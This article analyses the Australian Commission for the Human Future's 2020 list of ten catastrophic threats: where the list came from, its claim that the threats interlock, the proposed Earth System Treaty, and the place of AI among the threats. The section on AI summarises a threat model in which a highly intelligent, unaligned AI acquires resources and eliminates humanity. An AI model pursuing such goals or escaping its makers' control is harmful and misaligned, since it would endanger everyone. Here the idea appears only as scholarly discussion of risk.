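# The Commission for the Human Future's Ten Catastrophic Threats and the Place of Artificial Intelligence Among Them

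## The Commission, its 2020 report and the ten threats

The Commission for the Human Future is an Australian association of researchers and citizens concerned with dangers to civilisation and human survival. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it published a list of ten such dangers, including climate change, nuclear war and food shortage, and called on the world to solve them together. The list places artificial intelligence (AI) under "powerful, uncontrolled new technologies", along with biotechnology, nanotechnology and autonomous weapons, rather than giving it a separate entry.

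Philosophers and scientists at Oxford and Cambridge had been compiling similar lists for years, and the Commission thanked institutes at both universities in an appendix. But most of the Commission's own members were doctors, ecologists, climate scientists or former public servants, and their list closely follows one that a science journalist had published four years earlier.

### Origins

The Commission began in Canberra. The Guardian's story on its first report traces it to a workshop on existential risks that the Australian National University (ANU) held in 2017. The ANU Institute for Climate, Energy and Disaster Solutions carried the story as *Ten threats to humanity's survival identified in Australian report calling for action* (2020). In The Conversation's *There are 10 catastrophic threats facing humans right now*, Hunter and Hewson (2020), two of the Commission's board members, write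 that discussions among the university's emeritus faculty led to its formation in 2019. The Commission's secretary, the epidemiologist Bob Douglas, traces it in *Surviving the mega-threats to our world* to talks between ANU and Australia21, a non-profit think tank of which he was a director.

John Hewson, an ANU economist and former federal opposition leader, chaired the Commission. Its founders complained that no government recognised all the threats as one related problem or had a policy for human survival. They meant to warn the public, help devise solutions that fitted together and act as a clearing house for research. They could cite the summer of 2019–20, when Australia had drought, bushfires and towns running out of water. Hewson called COVID-19, which followed, "a dress rehearsal for other threats to come".

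### The round table of March 2020

The first report came out of an online round table on 28 March 2020. The round table had three Zoom sessions, each with at least thirty people and lasting more than an hour and a half. Most contributors had sent in a page of key points beforehand. The editors were Hewson, Douglas, the cardiologist Arnagretta Hunter, the television producer Alison Leigh and the science writer Julian Cribb. They combined the points and the transcripts into a report, which the Commission for the Human Future (2020) published on 22 April as *Surviving and Thriving in the 21st Century*.

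An appendix lists 38 contributors, though Douglas counts 37 participants and Hunter and Hewson count more than 40. About a dozen worked in medicine or public health. Another sizeable group came from ecology and climate science, including Will Steffen, a former director of ANU's Fenner School, and Mark Howden, a vice chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The rest included economists, a demographer, a former head of the defence department, a cognitive scientist and two students. Thirteen of the 38 sat on the Commission's board or held an office in it, and six were directors of Australia21, so a good number of the participants already agreed that the subject was urgent.

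Toby Walsh, a professor at the University of New South Wales who campaigns for limits on the use of AI, was the only contributor who gave AI as a field of work. Rumtin Sepasspour, a public servant in foreign policy and national security, had been a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and took part as a board member. Neither was among the editors. The group was much better placed to judge soil loss or nuclear disarmament than machine learning.

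### Cribb and the book behind the list

Cribb grew up in Britain, moved to Australia in the 1960s and became a newspaper reporter. He edited several papers and magazines and later ran public awareness for CSIRO, the Australian government's science agency. His books gradually shifted from farming to survival. *The Coming Famine* (2010) is about feeding ten billion people, and *Poisoned Planet* (2014) is about man-made chemicals. The third book in the trilogy, *Surviving the 21st Century*, covers ten "existential challenges" and ends each chapter with advice for governments and individual readers. Springer published it in September 2016 with a 2017 copyright date.

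The Commission's ten threats match the ten in Cribb's book one for one. When the editors introduce their list, they cite the book in a footnote for a detailed description of the risks. The Commission already referred to ten threats in the communiqué it issued on the day of the round table, which suggests that the number was set before the discussion. Cribb's influence also shows in smaller ways. In the chapter on population, the editors name three sources of warnings that the world ignored: Thomas Malthus in 1798, the Club of Rome in 1972 and Cribb in 2017. Four of the round table's contributors, including Douglas, had written endorsements of the book that appear on its publisher's page.

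The table sets the two lists side by side, in the Commission's order, with the main fear that the editors attach to each entry.

| The Commission's list (2020) | Cribb's list | What the editors fear |
|---|---|---|
| Decline of natural resources, especially water | Resource depletion | Humanity already uses 1.75 times what the Earth can regenerate in a year, and scarcity will follow. |
| Collapse of ecosystems and mass extinction | Mass extinction | At least a million species face extinction, and people depend on the systems those species support. |
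| Population growth beyond the Earth's carrying capacity | Population and urban expansion | Numbers approach 11 billion by 2100, with a "massive dieback" if birth rates do not fall first. |
| Global warming and sea-level rise | Climate change | Warming of 3°C by 2050 brings social chaos; 4°C before 2100 brings collapse. |
| Chemical pollution of the Earth and all life | Universal toxicity | Long exposure to small doses causes cancers and damages nerves, immunity and fertility. |
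| Food insecurity and failing nutrition | Food crises | Present farming cannot feed 10 billion people on a hotter planet, and hunger starts wars. |
| Nuclear arms and other weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction | Less than 1% of the world's 13,890 nuclear weapons could cause an abrupt ice age and a global famine. |
| Pandemics of new and untreatable disease | Pandemic disease | Viruses cross from ruined wilderness into crowded, closely connected societies. |
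| Powerful, uncontrolled new technologies | Dangerous new technologies | Society does not oversee them adequately, and misuse can make the other risks worse. |
| Failure to understand and act on these risks | Self-delusion | Misinformation and short-term politics delay action until it is too late. |

The largest change of wording is in the last row. Cribb's "self-delusion" is a fault of the human mind, whereas the Commission writes of a "national and global failure" and spends most of its chapter on politicians, vested interests and paid-for misinformation. Under either wording, the tenth threat differs in kind from the others, because a failure to act does harm by leaving the other dangers in place, whereas a virus or a warhead can kill people directly. Douglas partly acknowledges this in his own version of the list, where the tenth threat is the failure to prevent "these nine threats".

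### What the report means by catastrophic and existential

In a footnote, the Commission defines a catastrophic risk as one that "menaces human civilization in general" and an existential risk as one that "may potentially extinguish the human species". By these definitions, a war that destroyed every government and most cities but left millions of survivors would be catastrophic but not existential.

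The editors do not keep to their footnote. They introduce the ten as catastrophic risks, but later call the same list "ten existential threats" and "ten catastrophic and existential threats". They single out nuclear weapons and climate change as direct threats to human existence. They also assert that chemical pollution puts human existence at risk, but their evidence is about chronic illness, which is serious but far from extinction. For most of the other entries, they do not argue separately that humans could die out. Hunter and Hewson's article on the report adds a third, milder grade, the "significant" risk, but does not sort the ten into the three grades. So when the Commission calls a threat existential, it is expressing alarm, not necessarily reporting a finding that the threat could kill everyone.

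### What kind of document it is

*Surviving and Thriving* is an appeal to the public. It makes one formal recommendation, that the nations and peoples of the Earth come together to prepare a plan for survival, and it ends with a form for joining the Commission at fifty dollars a year. The editors call it a summary of the discussion. They record no vote on the list of threats and no dissent from it, though phrases such as "the Round Table felt" suggest they were looking for common ground.

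The report also gives no method for choosing the entries. It does not explain how bad a danger must be to qualify, why there are ten, or what the group considered and left out. Asteroids and supervolcanoes, for instance, do not appear, perhaps because the Commission was concerned with harm that people cause. The report gives many figures but no probabilities, and it has only three footnotes, one containing the definitions and two referring to books by Cribb. It attributes the forecast that 4°C of warming would bring down civilisation to unnamed "national security experts". Much of the group's expertise was real, and specialists could no doubt have supplied references for many of the numbers, but the report gives readers little help in checking them.

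Without probabilities, the report gives no basis for deciding which threat matters most. Hunter and Hewson describe the ten as "not prioritised over one another", and Hewson told The Planetary Press, an environmental news outlet, the following year that "we don't prioritize". Yet the 2020 report calls nuclear weapons and climate change "the two greatest threats" to civilisation, and Douglas, writing in 2021, thought that misinformation and denial were perhaps the most serious of all. The Commission's goals included a Human Survival Index, which would track indicators for climate, resources, population, pollution and other risks. The index might have made it easier to compare the threats, but it was still only a plan in the report.

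### Later round tables, and a second body

The editors promised a series of round tables to review each risk in more detail "during the coming months". Some risks needed this more than others, because the chapter on solutions has headings for climate, nuclear weapons, the environment, food, population and pollution, but none for pandemics or new technologies.

The Commission turned first to food, and on 29 June 2020 it announced the report of its second round table (Commission for the Human Future, 2020). The report called for a renewable world food system that would recycle water and nutrients and produce more food in cities and the deep oceans. Cribb had proposed much the same programme in *Food or War* the year before. There is no sign that the Commission later held a round table on technology or AI. Hunter later hosted a webinar for the Commission, *Toward our Human Future*, with Luke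 Kemp, a Cambridge researcher on the collapse of societies. Hunter named AI there among the commonly agreed catastrophic risks, but the discussion was mainly about democracy, economics and community.

By early 2021 the name Council for the Human Future was also in use. CAMD's *Delivering the Human Future* (2021), a notice on the website of Australasia's museum directors, invited the public to the Council's online conference in March. Hewson was chairman and Cribb a speaker. The ten threats were the same, and Hewson listed them to The Planetary Press in almost the same words as the 2020 report. The programme, which survives as WWF Italy's *Delivering the Human Future*, gave most of the threats a lecture each. Walsh's lecture on the risks of AI, at the end of the first day, is the closest either body is known to have come to holding a session on AI.

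The evidence suggests that the Council was a separate organisation, not the Commission under a new name. Hewson spoke of having "recently established" the Council, and Douglas called it "a new body" in The Canberra Times' *Is it too much to ask to spend some time on long-term human survival?*. The Commission carried on under Hunter, with its own website. Policy Forum's *Arnagretta Hunter*, a profile from 2022 or later, still lists her as its chair. It is unclear why the group came to have two organisations for one list of threats.

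The Council has been the more visible of the two since then, and Cribb has done much of its public work. In July 2023, Cribb's *We need an Earth System Treaty to save civilisation* (2023) publicised the Council's proposal for a single binding agreement under the United Nations covering all ten threats. On 27 and 28 July 2024, the Council and the Club of Rome, the international network behind *The Limits to Growth*, held an online round table, with Cribb as co-ordinator. Their report, *Roundtable on the Human Future* (Club of Rome and Council for the Human Future, 2024), lists 24 organisations, most of them environmental, from Extinction Rebellion to the Post Carbon Institute. It supports the treaty and calls for a world plan of action. This meeting also considered all the threats together, with "uncontrolled use of AI" as one item in a long list of crises.

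The record for 2025 and 2026 is thinner. Cribb gave a speech on the "Earth Emergency" to an American health conference in 2025, which circulated as *Tackling the Earth Emergency* (Cribb, 2025), but he did so independently of the Council. It is uncertain what the Council has done since the 2024 round table or whether Hewson still chairs it. The Commission's present state is also unclear. Hunter's more recent profile, Natural Hazards Research Australia's *Dr Arnagretta Hunter*, does not mention the Commission and describes her as chair of Global Shield Australia.

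## How the threats are said to interlock, and what follows from it

The Commission's editors argue that because all ten threats are connected, humanity must tackle the whole list at once, and no solution to one threat may aggravate another. This is the Commission's central claim, and the Council later based its proposed treaty on the same idea.

### From shared causes to a joint solution

The editors trace the threats to a huge increase in population and consumption, an economic system that rewards growth and ignores the damage, and politicians who cannot plan for future generations. They also blame rivalry between states and the habit of passing waste on to other countries. In *Ten threats, one emergency*, a recent article for the Australian commentary site Pearls and Irritations, Cribb has since reduced the causes to four: overpopulation, overconsumption, overpollution and money. Population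 and short-term politics also appear among the ten threats, so the list mixes causes with their effects.

The editors then describe how one threat worsens another. A nuclear war would bring famine. Clearing forests exposes people to new viruses. Farming and food distribution produce 30% of greenhouse emissions, and the resulting warming damages harvests. Misinformation delays action on climate, and armed forces are adding AI to nuclear arsenals in ways that may make them more ready to use the weapons. The editors think food connects all the threats.

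They conclude from this that the ten threats form one system, which the world cannot repair piece by piece. This conclusion is stronger than the premises support. If several threats share a cause, governments have a good reason to tackle that cause first, but not necessarily to do everything at once. If one threat worsens another but not the reverse, governments can address the first alone, and solving it also helps with the second. The case for a joint solution is strongest where two threats worsen each other, but even there, progress on one should slow the other.

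Cribb and the editors themselves mention problems that the world solved or reduced separately. Cribb's book recounts how a vaccination campaign led by the World Health Organization wiped out smallpox by 1980, which required no agreement on climate or food. The editors cite the separate treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines as models for a nuclear ban. These examples are consistent with a weaker but still useful claim, that anyone planning a remedy for one threat should check how it would affect the other nine.

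### Desalination and the renewable food system

Cribb's book describes how desalination, a remedy for drought, can make drought worse. During Australia's Millennium Drought, four major cities turned to desalination plants, which produced 460 gigalitres of fresh water a year. The drought eased a few years later and the cities mothballed the plants. By the early 2010s the world had more than 17,000 desalination plants, which made over 80 gigalitres a day. Most ran on fossil fuels, so they added to global warming. Warming makes droughts fiercer and more frequent, which gives cities a reason to build more plants.

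Cribb does not estimate the strength of this loop, and it is probably weak. Suppose a plant needs 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each cubic metre of water, and each kilowatt-hour releases 0.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Making 80 gigalitres a day would then release about 80 million tonnes a year, or roughly 0.2% of the world's carbon emissions from fossil fuels. A city short of drinking water might reasonably accept those emissions, or it could avoid most of them by running the plant on wind or solar power. The example is a good reason to look for side effects, but it does not show that a city must solve drought and warming together.

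The 2020 report's renewable food system is meant to ease several threats at once. It includes regenerative farming, which rebuilds the soil, as well as the recycling, city farms and ocean food production that the Commission's second round table also promoted. It would feed everyone and free up to 25 million square kilometres, about half the world's farmland, for forests and wildlife, which would slow extinction. The restored soil would take carbon out of the air, and secure food supplies would remove a major cause of war.

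Each of these benefits depends on conditions that the editors do not examine. Farmers can give up land only if the remaining land produces enough food, and regenerative methods can yield less per hectare than intensive ones. Indoor farms in cities may use a lot of electricity. Nutrients recycled from sewage can carry some of the chemicals that the Commission wants out of the food supply. The editors also claim, without a source, that two-thirds of the past century's wars began in disputes over food, land and water. "Land" could cover many border wars that had little to do with hunger, and better farming would not have prevented those. The food system might well help with several threats, but the editors have not shown that it would deliver all these benefits at once.

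### Ninety possible links

Ten threats have 90 possible one-way links between them, since each could affect the other nine. The editors mention many of these links but never estimate how much a change in one threat alters the likelihood or severity of another. The closest they come is food's share of emissions and their figure for how few warheads could cause a famine. They also overlook cases in which one threat eases another, as when COVID-19 lockdowns briefly cut carbon emissions in 2020. A government that knew only that the threats are all connected could not tell which links to break first.

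Researchers who study "polycrisis" have tried to be more precise. They use the word for crises in several global systems, such as food, finance and health, that worsen one another and usually do more harm together than they would separately. They distinguish slow stresses from the sudden events that trigger a crisis. Before the financial crisis of 2008, for example, the stresses included opaque investments tied to overvalued housing and banks that depended heavily on one another, and the trigger was the collapse of Lehman Brothers. A stress in one system can also set off a trigger in another. Climate change disrupts habitats and brings people into contact with unfamiliar animals, which makes it more likely that a virus will cross over to humans and start a pandemic. Spelling out each step allows other researchers to test it.

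Some leading researchers in this field agree with the Commission that governments cannot resolve entangled crises one by one. But they admit they know little about how the crises cause one another, and much of their advice is more modest than solving everything together. For example, they recommend buffers against simultaneous harvest failures and communications that keep working when the power grid fails. The research is also at an early stage. In *Global Systemic Stresses*, Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025) examine the slow pressures behind polycrisis. In mid-2026, their employer, Canada's Cascade Institute, was still developing a model of how systems interact.

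Other researchers have started to measure how often shocks coincide. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *The dynamics of polycrisis* (2025) describes a study by Louis Delannoy and colleagues of sudden shocks, such as floods, banking collapses and armed conflicts, in 175 countries from 1970 to 2019. They sorted the shocks into six types and counted how often different types struck the same country in the same year. This overlap increased until 2000, then levelled off or fell slightly. In Asia up to 75% of shocks coincided with others, compared with 25% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Climate, conflict and technological shocks were especially likely to occur together, though "technological" in disaster data usually means industrial and transport accidents, not AI.

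These findings partly support the Commission. Shocks do cluster, but their overlap did not keep rising after 2000, as it might have if the threats were steadily compounding. The data stop just before COVID-19, so they exclude the case that most impressed the Commission. Clustering also does not prove that one shock caused another. A poor country with a weak government may suffer many kinds of disaster for the same reasons, and a large country will have more shocks of every kind in any given year. National disasters are also a poor guide to a nuclear war, which would have no close precedent.

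### When remedies conflict

The rule that a solution must make no other threat worse is hard to satisfy, because on a strict reading a single bad side effect would rule a measure out. Solar panels and batteries cut emissions, but they need metals from mines that use water and destroy habitat. Nuclear power also cuts emissions, but it can spread materials and skills useful for making weapons. The editors want the world to phase out existing fossil fuel projects by 2040. That would require a great deal of mining for new equipment, yet the decline of natural resources comes first on their list of threats. If governments applied the rule strictly, they might have to reject the Commission's own climate programme, and warming would get worse.

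The best reply is to apply the rule to a whole plan and compare the outcome with what would happen without the plan. More mining for batteries could then be acceptable if recycling and an end to coal mining left habitats and resources better off overall. Planners could also favour measures with several benefits. IIASA, a research institute in Austria, discusses such benefits as "resilience dividends". For example, a measure that prevents heat-related illness can also lower health costs and free money for further protection. IIASA wants more evidence on how often such gains occur, so planners cannot assume them. The editors come close to this more flexible reading in their chapter on solutions, where they ask that each remedy reduce risk all round "if possible".

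Even a good plan involves trade-offs. To decide whether a little more pollution is worth a lot less warming, planners need some idea of which matters more, and an unranked list offers them little help.

### Rankings in an unranked list

In practice, Cribb and the editors do rank the threats. The editors call nuclear weapons and climate change the two greatest, and describe population growth, combined with overconsumption, as the "underlying driver" of all the catastrophic risks. In his book, Cribb puts infectious disease "a long way behind" nuclear war, climate change, global toxicity and famine as a direct danger to civilisation or the species. He reasons that natural microbes seldom kill all their hosts and that doctors had contained new diseases such as Ebola. He worried more about pandemics that result from wars, famines and other disasters and then make them worse. The editors, writing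 in the first months of a pandemic, did not repeat this judgement.

Cribb and the editors are partly ranking different things. Nuclear weapons rank high because of the scale and speed of the harm they could do, destroying the human future "in an afternoon". Population ranks high because it contributes to other threats. But the deepest cause is not always the best place to start. Even if birth rates fell sharply tomorrow, the people already alive would keep the population high for decades, whereas the editors want carbon emissions halved by 2030. The Commission could have kept a single list and still rated each of the ten threats for severity, urgency and influence on the others. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord goes further by giving probabilities for the risks he considers.

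### Is overpopulation the root cause?

The editors give population an important role, but their figures for its growth are inconsistent. The number of people has tripled since the middle of the twentieth century according to the chapter on resources, but quadrupled according to the chapter on solutions. Tripled is right, since there were about 2.5 billion people in 1950 and 7.8 billion in 2020. A fourfold increase would have to be measured from the 1920s.

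Their forecast is also out of date. They cited the United Nations' projection of 10.9 billion people in 2100. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects that the population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, 700 million below the editors' figure. Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), an Austrian news story, still gave the 10.3 billion figure in July 2026. Women now have 2.3 children on average, compared with 3.3 in 1990, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. In more than half of countries the rate is below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) introduces a study that looks beyond the peak, to 2300.

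A lower peak does little to reassure those who see overpopulation as a root cause, because they think there are already too many people. Cribb argues that a species is overpopulated once its demands begin to destroy the environment it needs, and that humans passed this point some time ago. Pressenza, a news agency that has promoted the Council's treaty, repeats the Commission's estimate of how far humanity overuses the Earth's resources. It also carries an endorsement of the treaty from Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist whose book *The Population Bomb* (1968) wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s.

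Critics answer that the damage depends on consumption and production methods as well as population size. The editors' own figures support this point. They write that demand for resources has grown 40-fold in 120 years. The population grew about fivefold in that time, so demand per person must have grown about eightfold. The editors also estimate that humanity would need five planets if everyone lived like Americans or Australians. Birth rates are highest in poor countries, where people consume little, so lower birth rates there would do less for the climate in the near term than lower emissions in rich countries. Lawrence and colleagues identify a different demographic stress, the growing gap between ageing rich countries and youthful poor ones.

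Population multiplies many kinds of harm, because at any given level of consumption more people use more land, water and energy. But it is not the underlying driver of everything on the list. The nine governments that hold nuclear weapons, for instance, did not build them because of high birth rates. The editors are closer to the evidence in their summary, where they blame human numbers "and, especially, resource demands". The education, healthcare and family planning they recommend would be worth having in any case.

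### The Earth System Treaty

The Council wants to write the joint solution into international law. Cribb's July 2023 outline of the Earth System Treaty includes a universal ban on nuclear weapons and international plans for the climate, ecosystems, food, pollution and pandemics. It also provides for a technology convention, a World Truth Commission to expose disinformation and an "Earth Standard Currency". In his later article, Cribb emphasises that the treaty would bind its signatories to lower the human population and moderate resource use, though his outline makes the population reduction voluntary.

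Governments would negotiate, sign and ratify the treaty under the United Nations, and individuals, companies and other groups could then sign it. Douglas told Geoff Holland in an interview for The Planetary Press that nations would bind themselves to accept the treaty's standards and promote them at home and abroad. A private person's signature would be closer to a pledge, since treaties ordinarily bind states. Even the states' duties are still vague, because much of the outline consists of plans not yet written, and it sets no deadlines or penalties.

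Putting everything in one treaty could also make agreement harder. None of the nuclear-armed states has joined the existing treaty banning nuclear weapons, and four of them, China, the United States, India and Russia, are among the largest emitters of greenhouse gases. If the same treaty contained the nuclear ban and the climate plan, these countries would have a reason to refuse both. Supporters could reply that a broad negotiation gives governments more to trade. Governments negotiated the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea as a package, although the United States never ratified it.

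No government appears to have proposed the Earth System Treaty at the United Nations. Cribb wrote in 2023 that it would take only one country to do so, and asked whether such a country existed. Douglas hoped it might be Australia. He wanted to make the treaty a topic in the Australian Capital Territory's election of October 2024, but said he was unsure whether the movement could succeed. The Council for the Human Future has also appealed to the public through a petition, *Save a Habitable Earth for our Children*, which it launched in August 2023. The petition page lists the decision maker as "Everyone" and the status as "Awaiting response". The petition had 5,075 signatures by May 2026.

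## How AI is treated, from the 2017 book to 2026

Cribb gave AI more thought in his 2017 book than the Commission did three years later. The discussion is easy to miss because it comes in a chapter on cities, after passages on pandemics and engineered viruses. Cribb describes giant cities as hatcheries for unregulated advances in biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI.

### "Machine Minds"

Under this heading, Cribb begins with two warnings from 2014. The cosmologist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that an advanced AI could redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, expected something seriously dangerous to happen within five to ten years. Neither man was an AI researcher, and Cribb doesn't explain their reasons as well as he conveys their alarm.

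He also quotes a January 2015 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Hawking, Musk and thousands of others signed the letter, which asked for research to make AI reliable and beneficial, on the principle that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Cribb thought this was a bit like asking chemists to invent better antibiotics but leave poison gas alone. The comparison misses part of the letter's point, because a chemist who makes poison gas knows what it is for, while the letter was also about systems that might not behave as their makers wanted.

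Cribb expected that by the middle of the century, most countries' armies, police forces and security agencies would have weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. But he thought AI might pose a greater danger if a machine tried "for reasons of its own" to dominate, supplant or eradicate humans.

### The 2015 report on twelve risks

Cribb took his account of how such a machine would behave from *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that studies threats to humanity. Pamlin and Armstrong looked for dangers with what they called "infinite impact", meaning the end of human life or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering with no recovery. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the chapter on the twelve risks. Dennis Pamlin,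 who managed the project for the foundation, wrote the rest. Toby Ord, then at the same institute as Armstrong, was one of many experts who advised them.

Armstrong argued that an extremely intelligent AI would be hard for its makers or any international regulator to control. Whatever its original goal, it would probably try to become more intelligent and acquire more resources, because both would help it reach that goal. A machine told only to prove as many theorems as possible, for instance, could find a use for every computer and power station on Earth. If its goal took no account of human survival, the AI would be driven to build a world without humans. Armstrong concluded that AI was unusual among the twelve risks because it was more likely to cause extinction than a lesser disaster.

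Researchers now usually call such a system unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not endorse. The argument assumes that the machine pursues its goal without limit and that its makers fail to build in any restraint, but not that the machine is hostile. Many goals need only modest resources, so Armstrong's phrase "almost all initial AI motivations" may be too strong.

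Cribb quotes the passage but explains the danger differently. The common concern, he writes, is that an AI would inherit humans' competitive instincts and ruthlessness without any moral duty to protect the species. This argument is weaker, because it is unclear why a machine would have those instincts. It also implies a different remedy, which is to give the machine morals, and Cribb asks whether anyone could. On Armstrong's account, the machine's makers need to know how to specify a goal and check that the machine is really pursuing it. Cribb concedes that none of the scenarios describes exactly how an AI would eliminate humanity.

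Cribb borrowed the foundation's account of AI but not its way of sorting risks. Pamlin and Armstrong searched the academic literature, compared the results with the priorities of organisations in the field, dropped any danger that people could not influence, and consulted experts. They gave AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology an entry each. They left out chemical pollution because its impact was too limited, and population growth because it caused harm through other risks. Cribb's list includes both and combines the three technologies into one entry.

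Pamlin and Armstrong also wrote that new technologies could reduce existing risks as well as create new ones. The Guardian's *Artificial intelligence and nanotechnology 'threaten civilisation'* (2015) makes the same point about AI. Cribb mentions safer cars and better medical diagnosis, but he does not ask whether AI might help with any of the other nine threats.

### Surveillance and the first remedies

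The book's discussion of surveillance is about as long as its discussion of machine minds. Cribb predicted that by the 2030s governments and companies would be able to follow almost everyone through phones, cameras and bank records, with AI picking out the people of interest. He called this the "nanocracy" and feared it would threaten human survival, because people who know they are being watched keep unpopular opinions to themselves, and a society that silences its critics will be slower to notice dangers such as climate change.

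As evidence, he cites a study by Elizabeth Stoycheff of Wayne State University, who found that government monitoring could discourage people from expressing minority views online. This supports the idea that surveillance has a chilling effect, but doesn't show that the effect is strong enough to stop a whole society from responding to a threat. People in open societies have also ignored many warnings.

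The book's remedies are mostly legal and ethical. Cribb wanted a code of ethics for research that might produce autonomous machine intelligence or killer robots. Scientists who broke it would face dismissal, a ban on publication and criminal penalties. He also wanted a new human right against mass surveillance and laws requiring public disclosure of advances in AI.

### AI as a tool in the 2020 report

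The Commission's 2020 report, which Cribb co-edited, describes AI as dangerous because people use it in ways that worsen other threats. According to the report, AI spreads false news about the climate, helps to manipulate elections, increases the use of resources, and lets those in power spy on whole populations. The chapter on nuclear weapons lists AI among the new capabilities that make the use of those weapons more likely by lowering the threshold. The report does not cover the possibility of a machine acting against its makers.

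They do not explain how AI would lower it. An automated warning system might mistake a harmless event for an attack, leaving leaders only minutes to decide whether to believe it. That would be a serious danger even with fairly simple AI. The other harms were also familiar in 2020 and suited a report about how threats interlock.

The change of emphasis left out the risk from unaligned AI, though. The editors write that these technologies can make other risks worse "if misused", but unaligned AI could do great harm without anyone misusing it, even if none of the other nine threats contributed. Cribb obviously knew this argument, and the editors do not explain why they dropped it. Perhaps a group with only one AI specialist, Toby Walsh, preferred to focus on dangers it could already observe.

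More than half of the chapter on technology is about politics. The editors complain that governments have lost their way on such matters, and they put their hopes in participatory democracy and conversations around the kitchen table. None of the eight headings in the report's section on solutions is for technology. The section's proposal that governments assess all kinds of hazards would cover AI, but only as one of the ten threats. The editors admit that their solutions "fall short of all that is needed", and no later round table is known to have filled this gap.

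### A changing label

The editors' name for the threat varies. In the main list the new technologies are "uncontrolled", and in the summary they are "uncontrollable". In an appendix the entry is "unregulated expansion of disruptive technologies and artificial intelligence", the only version to name AI.

"Uncontrolled", "unregulated" and "uncontrollable" describe different problems. People could still start to control an uncontrolled technology, and a government could pass a law to regulate an unregulated one. If a technology is uncontrollable, the only safe course may be not to build it. The editors probably did not intend these distinctions, but a reader looking for a policy needs to know which problem they meant.

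Geoff Davies, a retired geophysicist who later contributed to the round table, had already questioned the term "uncontrolled technology" in *To Armageddon on automatic*, a response to Cribb's book. He argued that technology is something humans do, so the term really means uncontrolled humans. This is a good answer to anyone who treats technical change as a force of nature. It works less well for unaligned AI, because a government might fully control a company whose engineers still could not predict what their system would do.

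Later texts vary the label. Cribb's July 2023 outline of the Earth System Treaty uses "ultratechnology". The list in *The urgent need for shared commitment and an Earth System Treaty* (Pearls and Irritations, 2023) returns to "uncontrolled" and adds that the technologies "can ruin all our lives". In his 2025 speech, Cribb called them "runaway technologies" that could cause "even extinction", though again only if people misused them or left them unregulated.

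### The Global Technology Convention

The missing remedies came mostly from Cribb. In 2023 he published *How to Fix a Broken Planet*, whose tenth chapter, *Healing Technological Mayhem* (Cribb, 2023), is about what he calls out-of-control ultra-technologies. The book proposed a Global Technology Convention to assess the risks of all new technologies before they did harm. The Council included the convention in its proposed treaty the same year.

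Cribb gave more detail in July 2025 in *When technology enslaves humans*, which lists nine dangers, from engineered viruses and geoengineering to microscopic plastic waste. He writes that scientists have warned AI could wipe out humanity, and that short of this it could wreck political and economic systems. He also mentions a fear that automated weapons might decide they no longer need humans. He covers each of these possibilities in a sentence or two, without any of the reasoning he quoted in 2017.

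Under the convention, independent experts would examine each technology's benefits and harms and publish their findings for regulators to act on. Cribb wants an agency like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to do the reviews, and he also compares the system to the way air safety authorities work. But the IPCC assesses published research and has no licensing power, so an AI company could ignore a critical review from a similar agency. It could not ignore an order from a body with the powers of an aviation authority, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

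Cribb also proposes an initially voluntary "first do no harm" code for scientists and four new human rights. The rights would prohibit poisoning people with untested chemicals, creating dangerous new microbes, using killer robots against civilians and putting whole populations under surveillance. He accepts that declaring a right does not prevent the harm, but expects it to put pressure on governments and companies and give victims a way to seek redress.

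Even so, Cribb calls the technology explosion "a sleeping giant" compared with nuclear war or global heating, though he says it is waking fast and may be harder to control. He therefore ranks the threats here too, despite the Council's policy. This ranking is hard to reconcile with his warning about extinction unless he thinks extinction is far off or very unlikely, which he does not say.

By June 2026, Cribb's main worry about AI was economic. In *Artificial stupidity...and the well-worn road to technicide* (2026), he describes a model by the economists Brett Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas. In the model, each firm saves money by replacing workers with AI, but those workers are also customers. If every firm does this, demand collapses, yet no firm can afford to hold back while its competitors go ahead. Cribb calls this a mathematical proof that AI will destroy the economy, but such a proof holds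 only under the model's assumptions. In a real economy, governments could tax the profits and pay people an income, and new kinds of work might appear.

He also objects that data centres use a great deal of water and electricity. He puts AI's share at about 2% of the world's power, a figure that probably covers data centres of every kind. He claims that AI cuts brain activity by more than half when it takes over reading, writing and arithmetic. Even if that is true while someone is using a chatbot, it does not show a lasting loss of intelligence.

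Cribb calls the general danger "technicide", the death of a society that depends too heavily on one technology. His oldest example is Mesopotamia, where irrigation left salt in the soil until farms could no longer feed the cities. The idea applies well to a society that hands its essential work to AI and forgets how to do it. But in every example people overuse something passive, like a canal or a fuel, and the article doesn't discuss machines that pursue their own goals.

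### Are these technologies really unregulated?

In his recent Pearls and Irritations article on the ten threats, Cribb claims that AI and the other new technologies have "no regulation, ethical or public oversight or means of control". This is wrong about AI, because the European Union's AI Act has banned some uses since February 2025, including building facial-recognition databases from photographs scraped off the internet. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that month that fines could reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

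American states have also acted on AI. Marien's *Recent Reports and Articles on the AI Race, Impacts, and Needed Guardrails* mentions a Californian law that requires developers of advanced AI to report their safety protocols, and cites a count of about 100 AI measures in 38 states in 2025. In 2024, the Council of Europe opened for signature a treaty devoted to AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Marc Rotenberg, who helped draft it, introduces the treaty in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025).

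A narrower claim, that regulation is patchy and late, would be easy to defend. The AI Act excludes military systems, including the killer robots on Cribb's list. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

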